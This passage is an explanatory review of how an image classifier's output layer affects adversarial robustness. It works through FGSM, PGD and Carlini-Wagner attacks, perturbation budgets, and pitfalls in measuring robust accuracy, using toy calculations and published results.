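# How the output layer of an image classifier affects its resistance to adversarial attack

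## What is an output layer, and what does it mean to attack a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or ship. Most are neural networks, which apply a long series of simple numerical operations to the picture. The constants in these operations are called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them until the network labels its training images correctly. The last stage of the network is the output layer. The earlier stages, called the feature extractor, condense the pixels into a short list of numbers called features, and the output layer turns those features into a class. Many papers, including *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026), call the output layer the classification head.

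Small, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make a classifier return the wrong class, even though a person sees the same picture. Researchers knew of the problem in spam filters by 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct such changes for neural networks and simpler models. Most of the defences that have held up since then involve training the whole network differently or verifying its answers. A smaller line of research replaces only the output layer.

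### One image, from pixels to class

A computer stores a greyscale picture of a shoe, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, as 784 brightness values. In *GLL*, Brown, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a network for such pictures that first slides small filters over the image in three rounds. It shrinks the grid between rounds, until 7 × 7 positions remain with 256 numbers at each. Another layer condenses these 12,544 numbers into 128 features. Together, these layers form the feature extractor, which has almost two million weights. Khan and colleagues use smaller networks, which end in 16 features for handwritten digits and 64 for colour photographs.

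The output layer is usually linear. For each class, it has one weight per feature and one constant. It multiplies each feature by its weight, then adds the products and the constant to get a raw score for the class, called a logit. In matrix form, the logits are z = Wh + b, where h is the features, W the weights and b the constants.

For example, suppose the features are (2, 1), the constants are all zero, and the weights are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, −2) for ship. The logits are then 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 2 − 2 = 0 for ship.

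Softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. The probabilities are therefore 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for ship, and the classifier returns cat. Softmax never changes which class ranks first, since a larger logit always gives a larger probability. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) therefore omits softmax and compares the logits directly when searching for an image change that alters the class.

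Softmax matters more in training, which needs a single number for how wrong the network is. Cross-entropy, the standard choice, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the picture does show a cat, the loss is 0.41. If it shows a dog, the loss is 1.41, and if a ship, 2.41. Training computes the gradient of this loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels in the same way, and change the pixels to raise the loss.

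Researchers have replaced the linear layer with softmax in four main ways:

- Layers with fixed class targets assign each class a vector in advance, for instance a codeword of ones and minus ones or a class centre, and pick the class whose target lies closest to the network's output.
- Prototype layers store one or more typical examples of each class, learned during training, and pick the class of the nearest one.
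- Graph-based layers link images with similar features and let the labels of known images spread along the links to the unknown one.
- Altered softmax functions keep the logits but change the formula that turns them into probabilities, for example by rescaling the logits or replacing the exponential.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defences, defines it using a set of allowed changes. A change δ to an image x with correct class y succeeds if δ is in the set and the highest-scoring class for x + δ is no longer y. The set should be small enough that y remains the correct class for x + δ whichever δ the attacker chooses from it.

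Two norms, or measures of size, are common for δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, found by squaring every change, adding the squares and taking the square root. Of two changes, the one with the larger ℓ∞ norm can have the smaller ℓ2 norm. On a 28 × 28 image with brightness from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 values by 0.1 adds a faint haze to the whole picture, with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. Shifting one pixel by 0.9 makes a single glaring dot, and both norms are 0.9.

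The perturbation budget, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use. It must be stated with its norm and pixel scale to be meaningful. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set the budget at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, and at 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish attacks that keep the size of the change within a budget from attacks that try to make it as small as possible. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) formally defines the second problem as minimising the norm of the change, δ, subject to the class changing and every pixel staying in its valid range. These attacks yield an average distance, and a larger distance means a more resistant classifier.

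Attacks also differ in the attacker's goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack is harder because it must produce a class the attacker has chosen. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks more practical, but research on defences normally assumes white-box access to test how a classifier performs in the worst case.

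Two percentages summarise the outcome. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every allowed change. Nobody can try every change, and Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard (in general infeasible for large cases) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the classifier still gets right. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right, one attack breaks 30 of those, and another breaks 10 that the first missed. Robust accuracy is then at most 50%. A third attack might lower that figure but could not raise it. Published figures are therefore upper bounds, and some are well above the true value.

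Some papers report error rates instead of accuracy, so lower numbers in their tables are better. Brown and colleagues list 5.02 for an ordinary softmax network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which means the network gets 5.02% of them wrong and its natural accuracy is 94.98%.

### The image collections

Nearly all the experiments on output layers use a few public datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing, shoes and bags, which are harder to tell apart than digits. CIFAR-10 contains tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with 6,000 per class according to Krizhevsky, one of its creators. ImageNet is a large collection of ordinary photographs used in much of computer vision research, and Imagenette is a subset of ten of its easier classes.

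| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Training images | Test or validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Imagenette | varies; 64 × 64 in Khan and colleagues | 12,288 at that size | 10 | 9,469 | 3,925 |
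| ImageNet | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 150,528 at that size | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | 50,000 |

### Three things that a new output layer can change

The first is the decision rule, which determines where the boundaries between classes run, given the features. In the toy case above, the linear layer switches from cat to dog as soon as the second feature exceeds the first. The picture with features (2, 1) lies 0.71 from that line. Now put a prototype layer on the same features, with a cat prototype at (2, 0), a dog at (0, 4) and a ship at (6, −3). The picture is still classified as a cat, and the nearest boundary is now 1.34 away, almost twice as far, so the new rule is more robust for this picture. But a dog picture with features (1, 2), which was 0.71 from the linear layer's boundary, now sits exactly on the boundary. A new rule helps overall only if it places the boundaries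 better for the images that occur in practice.

The output layer can make a large difference to natural accuracy, at least. Brown and colleagues trained the Fashion-MNIST network described earlier with a softmax output stage of two linear layers, and it misclassified 45.42% of the test images. When they passed the same features to their graph-based layer, the error fell to 14.66%. This case is extreme, because they had deliberately made the network oversized and hard to train. On CIFAR-10, with standard networks and the full training set, the error rates of the two kinds of layer differed by about 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

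The output layer also affects which features the network learns, because the training loss reaches the feature extractor through that layer. When Brown and colleagues trained the Fashion-MNIST network through the graph-based layer from the start, the error fell further, to 8.90%. Robustness depends on how far a small change in the pixels can move the features. A boundary 1.34 away gives no protection if an attacker can shift the features by 5 with a change that nobody would notice. Khan and colleagues stress that, even with their own prototype layers, an unconstrained extractor can turn an arbitrarily small pixel change into an arbitrarily large movement of the features, so a large distance to the boundary in feature space does not guarantee that crossing it takes a large change to the image.

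The third is the gradients that an attacker sees, which can change while every decision stays the same. Multiplying all the weights of the toy linear layer by 200 changes the logits to 400, 200 and 0. Every picture keeps its class, but the probability of dog drops from 0.24 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss for cat and its gradient also round to zero. The adversarial examples all still exist, but the gradient no longer gives an attacker a direction to follow. More generally, according to *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

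Only a change in the features or the decision rule can make a classifier more robust. By definition, robust accuracy depends only on which class the classifier returns for each allowed version of the image, and the features and the decision rule together determine that class. Two classifiers that return the same class for every possible image therefore have the same robust accuracy, however much their gradients differ. Gradients do affect how quickly a particular attack finds an adversarial example. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Researchers use the term "gradient masking" for defences that work only by making the gradients useless.

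An output layer can also affect robustness through training, because the gradients that flow back through it shape the features. Brown and colleagues compare their layer, which computes exact gradients, with an earlier graph-based layer called WNLL, which trains with stand-in gradients taken from a linear layer. If the two layers differ in robustness, the exact gradients may have produced better features, the stand-in gradients may lead the attacker to different images, or both may be true.

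Experiments can partly separate the effect of the output layer from that of the features. Khan and colleagues train the feature extractor once, freeze it, and fit different output layers on top, so the models share the same features but use different decision rules. The attacks also differ, because they attack the prototype layer through its own loss function and the linear layers through cross-entropy. The prototype layer could therefore score higher because its boundaries are better or because the attack works less well against it.

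## How do the attacks work, and what does each one measure?

Experiments on output layers mostly use three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. FGSM takes a single gradient step and PGD takes many, both within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, so it naturally gives a distance rather than an accuracy.

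### FGSM: a single step

With a budget of ε in the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker may move every pixel up or down by at most ε and wants to raise the loss L as far as possible. Solving this exactly for a neural network is usually out of reach. FGSM therefore treats the loss near the image x as if it were linear in the pixels. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then for a small change δ

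L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each term contains one pixel, so the attacker can deal with the pixels separately. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. The full perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method. It needs only one gradient computation per image, which made it cheap enough to use during training.

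Suppose a classifier labels a three-pixel image as cat or dog using the cat logit minus the dog logit as its score, where a positive score means cat. The score is linear in the pixels with weights (2, −1, 1), and for this image it is 0.6. The step moves each pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score. The pixels therefore change by −ε, +ε and −ε, and the score falls by (2 + 1 + 1)ε = 4ε. It reaches zero at ε = 0.15, and any larger ε changes the label to dog.

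In the ℓ2 norm, the shortest path to the boundary is in the direction opposite the weight vector. Each unit of distance lowers the score by √(4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.449, so the boundary is 0.6 / 2.449 ≈ 0.245 away, and the pixel changes are −0.2, +0.1 and −0.1. The ℓ∞ solution changes no pixel by more than 0.15, but its ℓ2 norm is slightly larger, at 0.26.

FGSM is exact here because the score is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this with logistic regression, a linear two-class classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25. They also pointed out that the attack can move the score further when there are more pixels. If 784 weights have an average size of 0.1, a change of only 0.1 per pixel can move the score by 7.84.

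FGSM often works on neural networks even though they are not linear. With the same step of 0.25, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the images. They took this as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that explanation. A typical network is made up of many linear pieces, and the paper found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, with more changes of piece along the FGSM direction than along a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly on the way from an image to one of their adversarial examples, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible, since a path with many small bends can still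 be nearly straight. The accuracy of the linear approximation varies from one network to another, and the success of a single-step attack depends on it.

### Iterative FGSM and PGD: many small steps

Here is a curved case in which a single step fails. Suppose that changing one pixel by a and another by b gives the score

0.12 − a − 0.2b + 10ab

and that the image keeps its correct class while the score is positive. The budget is 0.1 per pixel. At the start, raising either pixel lowers the score, so FGSM raises both by 0.1. But the last term then adds 0.1, and the score ends at 0.10, still positive. An attacker who moves by 0.025 at a time and recomputes the gradient after each step does better:

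| Step | Change a | Change b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.031 |
| 4 | 0.100 | −0.050 | −0.020 |

After the first step, the gradient for the second pixel has changed sign, so the attacker stops raising that pixel and starts lowering it. The fourth step changes the predicted class. A fifth step would take the first pixel to 0.125, which exceeds the budget, so the attacker would set it back to 0.1.

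This is iterative FGSM, also known as the basic iterative method. PGD in the ℓ∞ norm is the same procedure, usually with a random starting point:

1. Start at the original image (iterative FGSM) or at a random point within the budget (PGD).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by the step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Clip the result: return any pixel that is more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid brightness range, to the nearest allowed value.
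5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used a step of one brightness level out of 255. For a budget of ε, they took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, so a budget of 8 gives 10 steps. They compared FGSM, which takes a single step, with iterative FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but raising the budget to 32 made little further difference. At budgets below 48, iterative FGSM made the network misclassify more images than FGSM did, with much finer changes to the picture.

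If the step size is too small, the attack never reaches the edge of the allowed region, and if it is too large, the attack has the same problem as FGSM. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) describes iterative FGSM without restarts as highly sensitive to step size and proposes drawing it at random. Khan and colleagues, whose prototype layers came up earlier, set it to 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. A pixel can then move 2.5ε in total, enough to cross the whole allowed range of 2ε from any starting point.

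The random start helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading or close to zero, which can happen if training has flattened the loss there. A restart repeats the whole attack from another random point, and the tester counts the image as broken if any run changes its predicted class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made PGD the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does.

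They also measured how well two networks resisted the attack as it became stronger. Both had gone through adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that are attacked anew at each training step.

| Attack in Mądry and colleagues | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, fewer steps | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
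| PGD, more steps | 91.8% (100 steps) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

On CIFAR-10, testing only with FGSM would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. The MNIST column shows that restarts can matter even when the runs end with similar losses. A slightly higher loss can change the class of an image near the decision boundary, and the attack succeeds if just one of the twenty runs reaches that loss.

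Adding restarts can strengthen an attack even when adding steps barely does. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack went to 100 steps without restarts. With 1,000 restarts as well, accuracy fell to 52.9%. The 52.9% figure comes from a sample of 1,000 test images, so chance could explain a point or two of the drop, but probably not all of it. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

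Restarts do not necessarily change which of two models appears more robust. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two kinds of attention, a component of many recent image models. Rerunning PGD from three random points per image made it more successful against both kinds but did not change their ranking. For output layers, the effect of restarts should be checked case by case, because a new output layer may alter the gradients that the attack follows.

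### The Carlini-Wagner attack: the shortest way out

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest δ that makes the classifier return a chosen target class t. An optimiser cannot easily handle the condition on the class, because the class jumps from one value to another and gives no sign of getting close. They replace it with a function f that reaches zero when the attack succeeds, and add this to the distance:

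minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

The z's are the logits. The difference inside f is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. Many papers call this difference a margin, although it is not a distance in the image. While it is positive, the attack has not yet worked. The constant κ, or confidence, sets how far the optimiser should raise the target's logit above the largest other logit. With κ = 0, f stops falling as soon as the two are equal, and only the distance is left to reduce. For untargeted attacks, the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) uses the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit.

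Pixels must also stay in their valid range. PGD clips them, but clipping can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel in terms of a new variable u:

x + δ = ½(tanh(u) + 1)

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 and the optimiser can vary u freely. A u of 0 gives mid-grey, and a u of 2 gives 0.98. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite u, so *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), another attack library, multiplies by a constant to keep the computation within numerical limits.

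The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to changing the classification relative to keeping the perturbation small. In the three-pixel example, f equals the score, which starts at 0.6, until the score falls to zero. Minimising the sum exactly gives δ = −(c/2) · (2, −1, 1), which lowers the score to 0.6 − 3c. If c is 0.1, the best solution leaves the score at 0.3, so the image is still classified as a cat and the attack fails, even though the optimiser has found the exact minimum. At c = 0.2 the score reaches zero, at a distance of 0.245. Increasing c further doesn't change the solution, because f is already zero and moving further would only add distance.

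The attacker doesn't know the right c for an image in advance and has to search for it. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the attack doubles c until it succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked, and keeps the closest adversarial example it finds. In the example, a search starting at 0.15 would fail there, succeed at 0.3 and then 0.225, and fail at 0.1875, gradually approaching 0.2.

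With an exact optimiser, a very high c would work without a search. Real optimisers move in steps, and a high c can make them overshoot. Suppose c is 20 and the optimiser is plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. Its first step goes to a distance of 0.49, twice as far as necessary. From there, f is zero and the distance shrinks by 2% per step, so it is still 0.40 after ten more steps and takes about 34 to get back to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner saw the same pattern on MNIST. With c below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations.

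A thorough run therefore takes a lot of computation. To compare versions of f, Carlini and Wagner used 20 search steps with 10,000 optimiser iterations in each. Khan and colleagues use 9 search steps with 1,000 iterations, while *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) uses 9 search steps and only 50 iterations in total. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) found that the attack was the slowest to converge of the ℓ2 attacks it compared on MNIST, and attributed this to the need to tune c carefully.

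Carlini and Wagner's attack became famous for breaking defensive distillation, which retrains a network with a modified softmax. In 2016, distillation seemed to have cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on distilled and undefended networks alike. With randomly chosen target classes, the mean ℓ2 distance on MNIST was 1.76 for the undefended network and 2.2 for the distilled one. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.33 and 0.60. The distances are more informative than the 100% success rate, because Carlini and Wagner counted any adversarial example as a success, however large the change. Judged by distance, distillation added very little resistance.

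### Accuracy at a budget, or a distance

Papers usually condense the Carlini-Wagner distances into a mean or median. This summary can disagree with accuracy at a fixed budget about which classifier is more robust. Suppose two classifiers face the same three images, and the smallest successful perturbations are:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean distance | Accuracy at ε = 0.2 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
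|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 33% | 33% |
| Classifier B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 100% | 0% |

A has the larger mean distance, but B is much more accurate at a budget of 0.2 and less accurate at 0.5. Accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images whose individual distance is greater than ε, so one set of distances gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend reporting that curve. When they moved the ℓ2 budget away from its usual value on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

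A fixed-budget attack can also measure distances if it is run at different budgets to find the smallest one that works for each image. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) does this, then scores every attack by how close it comes to the best result that any attack achieved, with 100% for a perfect match. In the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, FGSM scores 62.9%, iterative FGSM 94.6%, and a version of PGD that adapts its step size 97.5%.

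Both kinds of measurement can overestimate robustness. An attack may miss a smaller perturbation, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the true one, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Mean distances have two further problems. First, averaging over successful attacks only, as Carlini and Wagner did, can make a weak attack look better than a strong one. Against the hardest target class for each image, one weak version of their attack had a mean distance of 2.93, compared with 6.03 for the best version, but it succeeded on just 18% of the images, presumably the easy ones. Second, images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack have a distance of zero, so including them lowers the mean of a classifier with poor natural accuracy.

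Most papers also use different norms for the two attacks, running PGD in ℓ∞ and Carlini-Wagner in ℓ2. Of two changes to an image, the one that is larger in ℓ∞ can be smaller in ℓ2, as with the haze and the single dot earlier. A classifier may therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other without contradiction.

"Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that the tester ran the full attack and then discarded every perturbation above a stated budget, which gives an ordinary accuracy at that budget. *σ-zero* (2024) does this with its own minimum-distance attack to compare it with fixed-budget ones. The phrase can also mean accuracy under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's f as the loss, which does not minimise distance. Mądry and colleagues label this attack "CW" and report accuracies of 94.0% on MNIST and 46.8% on CIFAR-10, at the same budgets as in the table above.

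The troublesome meaning is a run with one fixed c, few iterations and no limit on how much an image may change, after which the tester counts the images that kept their class. Without a limit, a strong enough attack can change almost any image's class, if necessary by turning it into a different picture. Cinà and colleagues therefore treat an attack's failures at an unlimited budget as a sign that it was applied incorrectly. An accuracy well above zero in such a test mostly reflects c and the number of iterations.

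Fixing c also makes comparisons between output layers unreliable. Multiplying the three-pixel classifier's weights and score by 200, as with the toy linear layer earlier, leaves its decisions and the distance of 0.245 unchanged, but the attack succeeds from c = 0.001 instead of 0.2. A tester who fixed c at 0.1 would find that the attack fails on the original classifier but succeeds on the rescaled one. Searching over c removes this difference, provided the search covers a wide enough range and the optimiser converges at each value.

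### Where the output layer enters

FGSM and PGD need a loss to climb, and the loss depends on the output layer. For softmax with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇L = Σᵢ pᵢ∇zᵢ − ∇z_y

The attack lowers the logit of the correct class y and raises the others, each in proportion to its probability. With two classes, the loss gradient is (1 − p_y) times the gradient of the difference between the incorrect and correct logits. In the cat example, p_y is 0.65, so the gradient is 0.35 times what it would be if the attacker worked on the logits directly. This factor shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in y. Taking the sign of the gradient removes the factor, so a small gradient doesn't weaken FGSM or PGD unless the computer rounds it to zero, as happened with the rescaled toy layer. With more than two classes, the probabilities also determine the weight given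 to each incorrect class, so a modified softmax can change the direction of the step as well as the size of the gradient.

Carlini and Wagner avoid this by using logits. They tried seven versions of f on MNIST, two of which measured the same gap between classes, one from logits and the other from probabilities. With random target classes, the logit version succeeded on every image and the probability version on 44%. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but at a mean distance of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit version. Their explanation is that probabilities change very little near the original image and sharply near the boundary. For one such loss, the gradient was about one millionth at the start and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c works for the whole search.

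Later attacks show similar effects. Cinà and colleagues compared two implementations of the self-adjusting version of PGD on ImageNet models. In the ℓ∞ norm, one scored 97% and the other 39.1%. The higher-scoring one used a ratio of differences between logits as its loss, which stays the same if all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The other used cross-entropy. They did not show that the loss caused the gap, but the gap is large enough that "we used PGD" does not adequately describe a test.

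Output layers without ordinary logits need a different loss altogether. The Carlini-Wagner f assumes one number per class, with the largest number winning. A layer that compares the network's output with fixed codewords breaks that assumption, since its outputs are coordinates and there may be more or fewer of them than there are classes. For such layers, *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018) replaces logits with distances:

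f(x′) = max( D(target class) − minᵢ D(other class i), 0 )

where D is the distance from the network's output to a class's codeword. This f is zero when the target's codeword is at least as close as any other, so it again matches the decision that the classifier makes. The same idea carries over to prototypes.

The graph-based layer of Brown and colleagues has no logits either, but an attacker could read its outputs as class probabilities and use their logarithms in place of logits. This would give the closest equivalent of the usual f, because for softmax the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

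An attack's loss can fit the output layer and still include a term that weakens the attack. Khan and colleagues train their feature extractor with an extra penalty when small image changes cause large feature changes. In preliminary experiments, they accidentally left this penalty in the loss that the attack maximized. The attack then changed images partly to raise the penalty, which has no bearing on the class, so the classifier looked much more robust than it was. They removed the term and published a warning about the mistake.

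## How is the size of the allowed perturbation chosen?

Most papers on robustness take their limit on perturbation size from earlier papers. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual limits in the ℓ∞ norm are 0.3 for MNIST (about 77 of 255 brightness levels), 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, wrote that they knew of no reasons given for the usual values. A few early papers do give reasons, but only in passing.

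### Where the customary budgets come from

Goodfellow and colleagues used a perturbation of 0.25 on MNIST and justified the choice in a footnote. Nearly every MNIST pixel is close to black or white and records roughly whether there is ink at that spot, so they expected a classifier to tolerate shifts of up to 0.25 in either direction. They also noted that people read the altered digits without difficulty. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used perturbations of up to 0.3 to attack a commercial image-classification service, which misclassified 84% of the altered digits. The paper describes the change as not affecting human recognition.

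Mądry and colleagues then trained and tested networks with perturbation sizes of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They wrote that the set of allowed changes should capture how similar two images look, but did not explain why they chose either size. They published their networks and invited others to attack them. According to Croce and colleagues, testing new attacks on these networks became common practice, which helps explain why the two sizes remained in use.

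The ImageNet budget used to be larger. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) compared three training methods at 16/255, using some networks from earlier work. None kept more than 7.5% accuracy under attack. In the attacked images, they saw what looked like parts of other objects laid over the original one, and suspected that the budget was too large. At 4/255, their own method reached 47%. Croce and colleagues later adopted 4/255 for the ImageNet ranking in RobustBench.

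For the ℓ2 norm, Croce and colleagues use a limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, citing only established practice. MNIST has no single standard ℓ2 limit. Risse and colleagues give 0.3 as a typical value, while Mądry and colleagues test limits up to 4.5 and remark that changes of that size could confuse a person.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets for the same dataset are not equivalent. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift all n pixel values by ε, which gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of ε√n. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that this norm is 8.4 for MNIST at ε = 0.3 and 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than a third of 1.74. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, this ℓ2 budget allows a shift of only 2.3/255 per value. An attacker could instead use all of it to shift one value by 0.5, or about 128 brightness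 levels.

### Can people see the change?

A perturbation of 0.3 on MNIST is visible, since it can turn a black background pixel dark grey. Papers often call adversarial perturbations imperceptible, but Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that the digits stay readable.

In photographs, perturbations seem to become visible somewhere between about 4/255 and 16/255. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) put the threshold at roughly 15/255 on ImageNet. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers original and altered face photographs side by side and asked them to pick the altered one or say that the two were the same. At 4/255 the volunteers did no better than chance, but when larger changes were allowed, many spotted the alteration.

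*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) used a harder task, in which people saw one image at a time and had to label it as altered or unaltered. Half the images were altered. People caught 42% of these at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. These rates are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on how readily people suspect an image, and participants also mislabeled more of the unaltered images at 8/255 than at 16/255.

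A second experiment in the same paper compared four attacks, all at ε = 16/255. Participants picked the 20 most suspicious of 40 images, believing that half were altered, when all of them were. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These percentages only rank the attacks, but they show that two perturbations with the same ε can differ greatly in visibility. *VIP* (2025) reports that perturbations are most visible in uniform regions and concludes that the right budget depends on the part of the image.

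Some recent papers no longer claim that their perturbations are invisible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its perturbations imperceptible even at 8/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, and found that changes at 8/255 score 0.067 on average, slightly below the 0.074 for cropping two pixels off the edge and resizing the image. The paper adds that a minority of its perturbations are visible on close inspection. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) opened its survey by showing people an image altered at 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed one. A change of 8/255 is therefore near the limit of what people notice in photographs, and some people will notice it.

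### Does the picture still show the same thing?

A visible change to an image can still make a fair test if the correct class stays the same. According to Croce and colleagues, the established perturbation budgets are meant to ensure that it does.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, checked this on MNIST. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a classifier's excessive sensitivity, so its output changes although the picture still shows the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reverse, invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the picture changes enough for people to give it a new label but the classifier's output stays the same.

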